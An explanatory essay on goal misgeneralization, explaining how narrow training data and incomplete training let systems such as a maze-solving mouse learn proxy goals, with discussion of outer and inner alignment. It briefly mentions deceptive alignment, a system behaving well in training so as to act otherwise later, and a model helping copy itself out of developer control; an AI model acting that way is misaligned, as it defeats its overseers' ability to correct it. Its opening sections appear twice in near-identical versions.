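# How imperfect training leads to wrong learned objectives: limited diversity and residual loss

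## What ideal of training do alignment arguments assume?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. Most modern systems acquire their behaviour through training. A program adjusts a neural network over many examples until the network scores well on a measure the designers chose. Because nobody writes a goal into the network by hand, the designers can only infer what it pursues from its behaviour, and a network can score well throughout training while pursuing something they didn't intend.

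Several proposals for aligned AI rely on an argument about what perfect training would produce. The designers choose a training objective, show that any system with the best possible score on it would behave as intended, and conclude that the objective is sound. Real training falls short of this ideal in two ways. The examples omit some kinds of situation that the system meets later, or include them too rarely to affect what it learns, and training usually ends before the system reaches the best possible score. Either shortfall allows the system to learn an unintended goal, and the two together allow a wider range of such goals than either does alone.

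### The mouse in the maze

Most of the terms used here come from a small experiment in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), which trains a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes.

The rule that gives the mouse's next move in every position of every maze is its policy, written π. The return of a policy in a maze θ is the reward it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less:

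V(π; θ) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The training distribution, Λ, is the full range of mazes that can turn up in training, with the frequency of each. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that its average return over Λ goes up.

The intended objective is to reach the cheese. "Go to the top-left corner" is a proxy objective, a different goal that calls for nearly the same behaviour on most training mazes. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing case, because the mouse would go to a different square under each goal.

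Much of machine learning uses answers instead of rewards. In supervised learning the system receives inputs together with correct outputs, and the score is a loss, a number that grows as the system's outputs depart from the correct ones. Language models start out this way, with the next word of a text as the correct output. The nearest counterpart for the mouse is regret, the return that a policy forgoes in a maze compared with the best possible policy there:

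G(π; θ) = (highest return any policy gets in θ) − V(π; θ)

A system's "learned objective" is the goal that best describes how it behaves after training, including in new situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar term, "behavioural objective", for the goal a perfect observer would infer from a system's behaviour alone. The paper distinguishes this from any goal the system represents internally and uses to choose its actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective in this sense, though a useless one (to behave like a bottle cap). A learned objective is likewise a description of the system's behaviour, and it may fit that behaviour only loosely.

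The idea that a trained network has a learned objective loosely fits the best-studied case. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced an experiment in which an agent was trained in mazes with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the experimenters then moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a related network that was trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, this network headed for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others. "Its learned objective is the corner" is a fair summary of such a network, but it leaves out the mazes in which the network headed for the cheese.

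### Outer alignment and the perfect limit

Hubinger and his co-authors divided the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training score and what the designers want, and inner alignment means closing the gap between that score and the goal the trained system pursues. They defined inner alignment only for systems that search internally for high-scoring actions, but many people now use the term more loosely. The mouse's designers want it to reach the cheese and reward it for doing so, so outer alignment looks solved. If the mouse runs to the corner regardless of where the cheese is, inner alignment has failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) argues that correct specifications are not enough for correct goals.

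In 2020 Evan Hubinger, the first author of the 2019 paper, defined more sharply what it means for a loss function by itself to match an intention. He called an objective function outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned, roughly, if humans would not object to what its apparent goal recommends when pursued without mistakes. In a footnote, he explained that a model in this limit has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, this means it follows the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences.

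Hubinger granted that practical training essentially never reaches this limit of perfect loss, but he defended the ideal as a response to Goodhart's law. More capable systems optimize harder for whatever measure the designers chose, and a measure that tracked the designers' intention under weak optimization may stop tracking it under strong optimization. If the models with the best possible scores are known to be aligned, the measure cannot diverge from the intention at that extreme, though Hubinger noted that it can still diverge before then.

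Hubinger also used the definition to compare proposals. One proposal trains a model to imitate a human who can consult that same model. The perfect imitator can be described in advance as an endlessly branching tree of humans who consult one another, and one can argue about whether such a tree would be safe. Another proposal trains the model to win a human's approval. Nobody really knows what the optimum looks like in that case, which Hubinger thought was a reason to prefer imitation. The comparison is between perfectly trained models, which no actual training run will produce.

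### The dispute over infinite data

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the appeal to infinite data. More data from the training distribution will not fix problems that arise because the system later encounters a different distribution. For example, training on a billion mazes with the cheese in the corner provides no more information about cheese elsewhere than training on a thousand does.

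Hubinger replied that by infinite data he meant all the data from both training and deployment. He argued that how often each data point appears then doesn't matter, at least in supervised learning, because a system with perfect loss must be right on every one.

Wentworth answered that this works only if identical inputs always have identical answers. His example was a system that predicts cancer from a medical scan. A scan does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so in an infinite data set the same image would appear many times, sometimes from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without. The best prediction for that image depends on the proportion of those patients who have cancer, so if that proportion differs between the training data and later patients, the optimal predictor for one group is wrong for the other. The problem extends well beyond exact duplicates,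 because any real learner treats some distinct images as the same.

Hubinger replied that he wanted a definition that set generalisation aside, so that one could judge the objective function alone. Under his definition, deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training so that it can act otherwise later, never counts against the objective function, because the system has to misbehave at some data point. Hubinger's aim is coherent, but Wentworth's example shows that the definition is incomplete until someone specifies which mixture of training and use the optimum refers to.

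Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, raised the opposite concern about the footnote. Any system encounters only finitely many data points in its existence, so a system that had memorised the answers to exactly those points would have perfect loss. He asked whether Hubinger meant every data point the system *could* encounter. Hubinger said no, because that condition was stronger than he needed and harder to define, since it depends on a counterfactual. He required the best answer on every input the system actually receives, both in training and in use. Another participant thought Ngo's point still held, since a memorised table would score perfectly but hardly seems aligned in any interesting sense.

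The reply does answer the crudest version of the objection to the definition, because a table that covers only the training mazes would fail in use and so would not qualify. But nobody can check the condition when the designers have to decide whether to release the system, because the inputs it will receive in use do not exist yet.

A rival definition avoids that difficulty by considering only the training data. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* defines outer alignment in reinforcement learning as the existence of an aligned policy that gets a higher average reward on the training distribution than any unaligned policy. Developers can at least investigate before release whether this condition holds. But the argument over Hubinger's definition raised a problem with considering only training. For example, a grid world's reward function might give 100 points for stepping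 on lava, while no training map contains lava. If only training counts, that reward function can count as aligned, because its disastrous clause never applies during training.

Much of this dispute is only about whether to classify failures of generalisation as outer or inner alignment problems. But the phrase "perfect training and infinite data" covers several assumptions that can fail separately.

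## What ideal of training do alignment arguments assume?

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue what their designers intend. Most modern systems acquire their behaviour through training, in which a program adjusts a neural network over many examples until it scores well on a measure the designers chose. Nobody writes a goal into the network by hand, so the designers can only infer what it pursues from its behaviour. A network can score well throughout training while pursuing a goal they did not intend.

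Several proposals for aligned AI rest on an argument about what perfect training would produce. The designers pick a measure, show that any system with the best possible score on it would behave as intended, and conclude that it is sound to train on. Real training falls short of this ideal because the examples omit some kinds of situation the system meets later, or include them too rarely to matter, and because training usually ends before the system reaches the best possible score. Either shortfall can let the system learn an unintended goal, and together they allow more such goals.

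### The mouse in the maze

Most of the vocabulary comes from a small experiment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) train a simulated mouse to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the top-left corner in nearly all the training mazes.

The rule that gives the mouse's next move in every position of every maze is its policy, written π. The return of a policy in a maze θ is the reward it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less:

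V(π; θ) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The training distribution, Λ, is the full range of mazes that can turn up in training, with the frequency of each. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error so that its average return over Λ goes up.

The intended objective is to reach the cheese. "Go to the top-left corner" is a proxy objective, meaning a different goal that requires nearly the same behaviour on most training mazes. A maze with the cheese somewhere else is a distinguishing case, because the two goals require the mouse to go to different squares.

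Much of machine learning uses answers instead of rewards. In supervised learning the system receives inputs together with correct outputs, and the score is a loss, a number that grows as the system's outputs depart from the correct ones. Language models start out this way, with the next word of a text as the correct output. The nearest counterpart for the mouse is regret, the return that a policy forgoes in a maze compared with the best possible policy there:

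G(π; θ) = (highest return any policy gets in θ) − V(π; θ)

A system's learned objective is the goal that best describes how it behaves after training, including in new situations. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a close equivalent, the behavioural objective, as the objective a perfect observer would infer from behaviour alone. The paper distinguishes this from any goal that a system represents internally and uses to choose its actions. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective by this definition, to behave like a bottle cap, though it isn't a useful one. A learned objective is therefore a description of the system's behaviour, and it may fit loosely.

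The idea of a learned objective loosely fits at least one well-studied case. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a maze experiment in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the experimenters then moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a related network, trained with the cheese somewhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network headed for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others. "Its learned objective is the corner" is a fair summary of such a network, but it leaves out the mazes where the network went for the cheese.

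### Outer alignment and the perfect limit

Hubinger and his co-authors divided the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training score and what the designers want, and inner alignment means closing the gap between that score and the goal the trained system pursues. They defined inner alignment only for systems that search internally for high-scoring actions, but many people now use the term more loosely. The mouse's designers want it to reach the cheese, and the reward is for exactly that, so outer alignment looks solved. If the mouse runs to the corner even when the cheese is elsewhere, inner alignment has failed. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes this point in its subtitle, which says that correct specifications are not enough for correct goals.

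In 2020, Evan Hubinger defined more precisely what it means for a loss function itself to match an intention. An objective function is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" is intent aligned, which means roughly that humans would not object if the model pursued its apparent goal flawlessly. A footnote explains that, in this limit, the model has optimal loss on every data point it ever encounters. In reinforcement learning, this means it follows the optimal policy for the environment it actually experiences.

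Hubinger granted that practical training essentially never reaches perfect loss, but he defended the ideal by appealing to Goodhart's law. As systems become more capable, they optimize the designers' chosen measure harder, and a measure that matched the designers' intention under weak optimization may stop matching it under strong optimization. If all the models with the best possible score are aligned, the measure and the intention cannot diverge at that extreme, though he also said that they can still diverge at lower levels of optimization.

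The definition also let Hubinger compare proposals by the perfectly trained models they aim for, though no actual training run will produce such models. If designers train a model to imitate a human who can consult that same model, one can describe the perfect imitator in advance as a branching tree of humans who consult one another, and argue about whether such a tree would be safe. If they instead train the model to win a human's approval, nobody really knows what the optimum looks like, and Hubinger thought this was a reason to prefer imitation.

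### The dispute over infinite data

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the appeal to infinite data. More data will not help if a system is trained on one distribution and later used on another, because the problem is the difference between the two. For example, a system learns no more about cheese elsewhere from a billion mazes with the cheese in the corner than from a thousand.

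Hubinger replied that by "infinite data" he meant all the data from both training and deployment. He argued that how often each data point appears then doesn't matter, at least in supervised learning, because a system with perfect loss must be right on every one.

Wentworth answered that this works only if identical inputs always have identical answers. His example was a system that predicts cancer from a medical scan. A scan does not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, so in an infinite data set the same image would sometimes come from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without. The best prediction for that image depends on the proportion of those patients who have cancer. If that proportion is different among later patients than in training, the predictor that is optimal for one group is wrong for the other. The problem extends well beyond exact duplicates, because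 any real learner treats some distinct images as the same.

Hubinger replied that he wanted to set generalisation aside to judge the objective function alone. This aim is coherent, and it lets him always class deceptive alignment (behaving well in training as a means to something else later) as a failure of inner rather than outer alignment. But Wentworth's example shows that the definition is incomplete until it specifies which mixture of training and deployment the optimum refers to.

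Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, raised the opposite objection to the footnote. Any system only ever encounters finitely many data points, so one that had memorised the answers to exactly those points would have perfect loss. He asked whether Hubinger meant every data point the system *could* encounter. Hubinger said he didn't, because that condition was stronger than he needed and harder to define, since it depends on a counterfactual. He required the best answer on every input the system actually receives, in use as well as in training. Another participant thought Ngo's objection still applied, since a memorised table would score perfectly but hardly seems aligned.

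The reply does answer the crudest version of the objection, because a table that covers only the training mazes would fail in use and so would not meet the definition. But nobody can check the condition before the designers have to decide whether to release the system, because the inputs from use do not exist yet.

A rival definition of outer alignment refers only to the training distribution. According to *How much alignment data will we need in the long run*, a reinforcement learning set-up is outer aligned if some aligned policy gets a higher average reward on that distribution than any unaligned policy does. The two definitions classify the mouse example differently. If the cheese is always in the corner during training, a cheese-seeking policy and a corner-seeking policy earn the same reward, so the set-up fails outer alignment under the rival definition. Under Hubinger's definition,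 the reward is fine and the problem has another source.

Much of this only concerns how to classify failures of generalisation, and which half of the alignment problem they belong to. But the phrase "perfect training and infinite data" also covers several assumptions that can fail separately.

### Six assumptions in one phrase

Learning theory already separates some of these sources of error. Kakade, in *Optimization for Big data*, lists three: the designers chose a limited class of models, they have a limited number of samples, and finding the exact best fit takes a lot of computation. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, add the last of these to learning theory and show that it changes the trade-offs for large problems.

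Alignment arguments assume that the model has enough capacity, but real model classes are limited. Hubinger's definition ranged over all possible functions, a class he conceded was obviously too large. A real network might be too small to compute routes to arbitrary squares. Running to the corner could then be the best policy it can represent, and further training would not change that. The arguments also assume that training reaches the lowest achievable loss. In practice, optimisation takes a lot of compute, so a network large enough to represent the cheese-seeking policy may still not arrive at it.

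Full coverage requires more than a large sample. Sampling error in the textbook sense shrinks as the sample grows, but the sample has to come from the right distribution, and Wentworth's complaint was that it often does not. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make a weaker assumption, that designers can train on distinguishing mazes once a person or search procedure has found them. They note that other methods may be necessary where no such case is available before release.

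They also assume correct feedback, meaning that the reward stays reliable in the distinguishing mazes. They flag this as doubtful in practice, since a designer who never thought about cheese outside the corner may have written a reward function that gives the wrong reward there. *How much alignment data will we need in the long run* treats all of outer alignment as a question of data quality in this sense, and points out that mundane mistakes by human raters could spoil a training scheme that is sound in theory.

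Full exploration matters only where the system's own actions determine what it learns from, as in reinforcement learning. If the cheese is at the end of a long detour and the mouse already has a habit of running to the corner, it may never reach the cheese, and so never get the reward that would correct the habit. The mouse then learns nothing from this maze, even though the maze is in the training distribution and coverage is therefore formally complete.

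The remaining and least visible assumption is that, for a system to be optimal on everything it ever encounters, training either anticipated all of it or continues during use and corrects the system as it goes. Continued training doesn't fully meet this standard, because each correction comes after a mistake. Ngo raised a related worry that the world changes, so "the environment it actually experiences" is not one fixed thing. Hubinger thought a more abstract description of the environment could include these changes. But he conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept at that point.

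### What "zero loss" can mean

Even a perfect system usually has a loss above zero. Some of the mazes in the experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues are unsolvable, so the best achievable average return is below 1. Discounting lowers it further, because with γ at 0.99 a reward that arrives after fifty steps is worth only about 0.6. In prediction, some loss remains because information is missing. If 30 per cent of patients with a given scan have cancer, the best possible prediction is "30 per cent", and the usual logarithmic loss for that prediction averages about 0.61 per patient. The next word of a sentence is uncertain in the same way.

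For this reason, the raw loss is a poor measure of how far training fell short. A better measure is the residual loss, which is the loss left after training minus the lowest loss any system could achieve on the same data. Below, "zero loss" means zero residual loss. Regret already includes this subtraction, so a mouse in an unsolvable maze has zero regret because it could not have done better.

The phrase is still ambiguous because it doesn't specify the data on which the residual is zero. If the data are a finite sample of a thousand mazes, a mouse that has memorised the route through each one has zero residual, but it may get lost in a new maze. If the data are the whole training distribution, the mouse must act optimally in every maze the generator can produce, including those it has not yet seen. This stricter standard rules out a mouse that has only memorised routes, but it still allows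 one that seeks the corner if the generator always puts the cheese there.

Only zero loss on every possible input rules out both, but no finite test can confirm that condition, and ordinary training does not aim at it. Hubinger's footnote does not fit neatly into any of these three senses, because its data points are finite in number, like a sample, but include the ones from use. An argument that establishes something about one sense needs a further step to apply it to another. The usual mistake is to draw a conclusion about all inputs from a low measured loss on a held-out sample, which is decent evidence about the training distribution.

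### The set of near-optimal policies

Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace the single perfect policy with a set. Since real training has finite resources, they suppose only that it finds some policy whose average return is within a small amount ε of the best achievable:

Π(ε, Λ) = all policies π with V(π; Λ) ≥ (highest average return any policy gets on Λ) − ε

Here V(π; Λ) is the average of V(π; θ) over the mazes in Λ. Because the mouse sees the whole maze and can in principle act differently in each one, the highest possible average return equals the average of the highest returns possible in each maze. A policy is therefore in the set exactly when its average regret is at most ε.

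When ε is exactly zero, every policy in the set is optimal in every maze that has a nonzero probability of appearing. How often a maze appears makes no difference, as Hubinger said of perfect loss. A policy that ignores the cheese in one kind of off-corner maze is excluded even if that kind is only one in a billion mazes. The policy is excluded only while those mazes can appear, so removing them entirely puts it back in the set.

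Once ε is above zero, how often each situation occurs matters a great deal, because the condition concerns an average and common successes can offset rare failures. If ε is 0.01, a mouse that takes a slightly wasteful route to the cheese in every maze may belong to the set. So may a mouse that runs perfectly to the corner and fails completely whenever the cheese is elsewhere, provided that such mazes are rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a share of at most ε is always rare enough. The two mice have the same score, although only the second has the wrong aim.

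A larger ε can only add policies to the set. The effect of changing diversity depends on ε. If ε is zero, taking a kind of maze out of training entirely can only add policies, but shifting the frequencies of mazes at a positive ε adds some policies and removes others. As distinguishing cases become rarer, the policies added are those that handle the common mazes well and fail on the rare ones, such as a competent corner-seeker.

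Training produces one member of the set, and the score does not determine which. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) stress that two neural networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so generalise differently. A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to find some of these solutions rather than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave inductive bias out of their model, so their results establish when a corner-seeking mouse can belong to the set, but not how often training would produce one.

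## Why does limited diversity leave the objective undetermined?

Suppose training always reaches zero residual loss, so only the choice of mazes can go wrong. If the cheese is always in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse and the cheese-seeking mouse earn the same reward, however long training goes on. The objective is then what statisticians call unidentifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the available kind would leave several possibilities open.

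In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and all the doors in training are red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" fit the rewards equally well, so in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to either. They conclude that most goal-directed systems that do well in such training will have the wrong goal, because the intended objective is only one of the many that fit. But they treat every fitting objective as equally likely to come out of training, whereas a strong inductive bias could favour the intended one.

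### The button and the lamp

The objective can stay undetermined even when the data contain a clue to it. In another example from the same paper, the only way to turn on a lamp is to press a button, and the lamp comes on ten seconds later. The designers reward the agent for the light. An agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. But each reward arrives when the lamp comes on, not when the button is pressed, so anyone who studied the timing would conclude that the reward is for the light.

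Training selects an agent by its outputs. The two agents press at the same moments and collect the same rewards, so the difference in their goals doesn't affect the score.

Hubinger and colleagues discuss a design that would use the clue, in which one component learns to predict rewards and a hand-written program searches for actions with a high predicted reward. Training scores the component on the accuracy of its predictions. A component that expected the reward at the moment of the press would be wrong every time, so training would correct it even if the agent already behaved perfectly. They add that training still does not fully determine the component's predictions in situations outside training.

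The objective remains underdetermined in the lamp example too. "Reward when the lamp comes on" and "reward ten seconds after a press" make the same predictions. The delay rules out the press as the immediate source of reward, but concluding that the lamp is the source requires assuming that the reward depends on the current state of the room and not on its history.

The designers could separate the two goals by disconnecting the button and adding another way to light the lamp, such as a wall switch. An agent that keeps pressing the dead button would then miss reward it could have gotten. If the designers only disconnected the button, neither agent could get any reward, so both would have zero regret and neither would be ruled out.

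### Counting the rivals

Once designers have thought of a particular pair of objectives, they can easily separate them, because with zero residual loss a single distinguishing case in the training distribution is enough. But the intended objective may have a vast number of rivals. Hubinger and colleagues argue that, to make it the easiest objective for training to reach, designers need a distinguishing case for every rival that is easier to reach. They say this gets exponentially harder as the intended objective gets more complex, if the ease of reaching an objective depends only on its length in bits.

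There are 2ᴸ − 1 bit strings shorter than L bits, counting the empty string. An intended objective of 10 bits therefore has up to 1,023 shorter alternatives, one of 20 bits has up to about a million, and one of 100 bits has up to about 10³⁰. If each alternative needed its own training case, ruling out all the alternatives to the 100-bit objective would be infeasible.

But one case can rule out many rivals at once. If every case eliminates half of the remaining rivals, 10 cases are enough for 10 bits and 100 cases for 100 bits. Suppose the intended objective is a general rule with 20 exceptions, each relevant in a different kind of situation. Leaving out any combination of exceptions gives a shorter rival, so there are 2²⁰ − 1 such rivals, again about a million. Twenty cases, one for each exception, rule out all of them, because every rival lacks at least one exception. If the designers overlook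 five of the exceptions, 31 rivals survive, and a million more examples of the other fifteen won't remove any of them.

The designers don't even need to choose the cases one by one, as long as the rivals disagree with the intended objective often enough. Suppose that each rival calls for different behaviour in at least a fraction p of the training distribution. The chance that a given rival fits m randomly drawn cases is then at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the expected number of surviving rivals is less than

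2ᴸ × (1 − p)ᵐ

For an objective of 100 bits and p of 1 per cent, this falls below one after about 6,900 cases. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to the objective's length, so doubling the length to 200 bits only doubles it. But it is also roughly inversely proportional to p, so if p is one in a million, the 100-bit objective needs about 69 million cases. If p is zero for some rival, no number of cases will remove it.

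The original argument also assumes that every string encodes a different, workable objective. Many strings would be meaningless or duplicates, so 2ᴸ − 1 is an upper limit. Real networks also don't store their goals as strings of bits, so length is at best a rough proxy for how easily training finds an objective.

Ranking objectives by length helps the designers in one respect. For any finite set of training cases, infinitely many objectives agree with the intended one on every case but differ elsewhere, such as "reach the cheese, except in this one maze", where the maze was not in the training set. No finite amount of diversity can rule them all out. Most are longer than the intended objective, though, because they contain it and add an exception, so the designers can mostly ignore them if training favours short objectives. Hubinger and colleagues call the task very difficult for a complicated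 objective, but not impossible. That seems fair if each case removes only a few rivals, but the exponential count alone doesn't show that the task is very difficult.

### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what reward function an agent is maximising from its behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a perfect observer who would use it to find a system's behavioural objective. The basic theory assumes that the agent acts optimally, which is also what zero residual loss implies. Its results therefore show how far a system's behaviour in training can narrow down its learned objective.

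Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number never changes which action is best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives the example of an agent that gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in four states. In any environment, it behaves exactly like one that gets 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, since it makes every action optimal. Amin and Singh call this ambiguity representational. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers an agent that adds a known task reward to its own unknown one. The known reward fixes the scale, and the paper proves that two unknown rewards then lead to the same optimal behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant.

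The ambiguity that matters here comes from watching the agent in too few environments. Amin and Singh call it experimental unidentifiability. In one of their grid worlds, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and go through y when this doesn't make the path to x longer. A second layout of walls reveals that y is rewarding too. A third shows that the agent goes to y instead of x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

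Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly how much a single environment leaves open. Their agent earns a bonus for acting randomly, so it tries every action sometimes and better actions more often. This makes it easier to read than a strictly optimal agent, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Even so, take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and assign any number v(s) to each state s. The reward

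f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

makes π the optimal policy. Here a is an action, π(a|s) is the probability of taking it in state s, λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness, and γ is the discount factor. The numbers v(s) turn out to be the total future value, including the bonus, that the agent expects from each state.

With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of n × k numbers. The policy provides only n × (k − 1), because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one, so n numbers are left undetermined. If a mouse can make four moves from each of 100 squares, the reward has 400 numbers and the behaviour determines 300 of them. The ambiguity arises because an observer can't tell whether the mouse moves to a square for the immediate reward or for what it can reach from there.

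A second environment can separate these two motives. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour of two agents with the same reward determines that reward up to a constant, provided that the effects of their actions, or their discount factors, differ enough. The difference is large enough when a particular system of linear equations has essentially one solution. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations come close to failing this test, the inferred reward is very sensitive to the errors that always arise in estimating a policy from data.

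Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward will be used for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) groups together all the reward functions that a given learning method could converge to with infinite data. If the purpose is to compute an optimal policy, any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one will work. Cao and colleagues discuss an example from a 1999 paper by Ng and others. A designer can add a reward when the mouse moves to a square with a higher "potential" and a penalty when it moves back, with an adjustment for discounting, and the optimal policies stay the same in every environment.

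An experimenter who can choose the environments freely needs very few of them to determine the agent's objective. Amin and Singh describe a procedure that begins by pairing up the states and letting the agent choose, within each pair, whether to stay or move to the other. Each such environment halves the number of candidates for the best state. After finding the best and worst states this way, the experimenter has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble between those two, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The procedure can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, it needs about 21 environments.

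Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic version, in which the experimenter could only put up walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in the estimated reward of any square was above 5, even for the best of 100 randomly generated mazes. With 25 mazes chosen by an algorithm for their expected information, the error was about 0.27. With 25 random mazes, it was about 0.97 at best and seemed to have stopped improving. Amin and Singh suggest that typical random mazes may have provided no further information.

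These results are encouraging for a designer who already knows what to vary. But the theorems are about rewards over a fixed set of states, and as Cao and colleagues note, nobody can identify the reward of a state that the agent never reaches. For the mouse, a full description of the state includes the position of the cheese. Suppose that an experimenter tries every possible layout of walls with the cheese always in the corner. The mouse's behaviour will reveal how much it values the corner square relative to the others, but not whether it values that square because of the cheese, since the experiment never includes a state with the cheese elsewhere.

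### A threshold in the number of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how the variety of training tasks affects what small transformers learn. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. The ones in this study predicted numbers and had no real goals, but they could learn either a rule limited to the training tasks or one that also works on new tasks. A hidden list of eight numbers, w, defined each task. The transformer received a sequence of up to 16 inputs. The correct output for each input was a weighted sum of its eight components, with w as the weights, plus random noise. The transformer had to predict each output from the earlier examples in the sequence. Working out a task from examples, without any change to the network, is called in-context learning.

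The experimenters drew M of these hidden lists at random and trained the transformer only on those, with fresh inputs and noise each time. They could calculate two ideal rules in advance. One averages the M training lists, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better, and has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks. The other, ridge regression, estimates w directly from the examples and is the best rule for tasks drawn from the full range of possible lists.

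With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the rule limited to those tasks, and did badly on new ones. With more tasks it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers then kept the number of tasks fixed and trained the transformer on more sequences from each. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), the extra data moved it away from ridge regression and made it worse on new tasks, while above the threshold it moved closer. A standard run used 128 million sequences, which is several thousand per task near the threshold.

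This result conflicts with the assumption of zero residual loss. The networks above the threshold learned the general rule only because they did not fully minimise their training loss. For any finite number of tasks, the limited rule has the lowest training loss, so a transformer with zero residual loss would follow it with 30,000 tasks just as it would with 30. In the corner mazes the training data fit both objectives equally well, but here the limited rule, which is the unintended one, fits slightly better. As the number of tasks grows, the two rules make more similar predictions and that advantage shrinks. Raventós and colleagues suggest that some implicit bias in training then leads the transformer to the general rule. So greater diversity can help without ruling out rival rules, but only if training stops short of the optimum.

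The threshold depends on the set-up. For a smaller transformer, it was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights in the network, lowered it. When the researchers lengthened the hidden lists from 8 numbers to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks to 2¹⁵ and then 2¹⁶. The number of tasks required grew about in proportion to the length of the lists, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that the variety needed must grow exponentially with complexity. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that the result is hard to carry over to language, because it isn't clear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure how diverse they are.

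### Variety in the dimension that matters

The post *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that the usual distinction between test cases inside and outside the training distribution is too coarse. It gives an example from object recognition, comparing the training data to an island. A familiar fork photographed from a new angle is on the island, and a new fork of a similar design is near the shore. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is far out at sea.

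Some gaps are harder to notice. If the training forks have three or five tines, a fork with four is in a lake, a gap with training data on most sides but none close by on an important dimension. If the training forks have three to five tines, a fork with six is in a bay. It resembles the training data in material, shape and lighting, but its number of tines is outside the training range. The post recommends filling the lakes with more examples and adding edge cases for the bays, after considering how the system should classify them. For language models, it proposes training on ordinary chat and also on high-stakes decisions, such as whether to help a user copy the model out of its developer's control. It presents this as one of several partial measures and says it is unclear how much it would help.

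In these terms, training mazes with the cheese always in the corner form an island that may be enormous in most directions but has no width in the direction of cheese position. A maze with the cheese in the middle is in a bay. It may look much like the training mazes, so a test of overall similarity might well classify it as familiar.

The post also distinguishes variation in relevant dimensions, such as the number of tines, from variation in irrelevant ones, such as surface patterns, and recommends both. The distinction is less clear when a designer doesn't know which proxies to worry about. Colour separates "reach a door" from "reach something red", but a designer might see no reason to vary it because it is irrelevant to whether something is a door. A dimension is relevant if some rival objective depends on it, and designers can't work that out from the intended objective alone.

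Even if each feature varies widely, the objective stays undetermined when two features always vary together. Suppose the designers move the cheese to every square of the maze but always put it on a yellow tile. This rules out "go to the corner", but "go to the yellow tile" still fits every maze. With zero residual loss, a single training maze with the cheese and the yellow tile on different squares would rule that out too.

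## Why does training stop short of the lowest loss, and what does it settle on?

A single maze with the cheese and the yellow tile on different squares rules out the wrong goal only if training reaches zero loss, which it doesn't in practice. The remaining loss is usually highest on rare cases, which by definition include the ones that distinguish the two goals.

### Where the residual loss comes from

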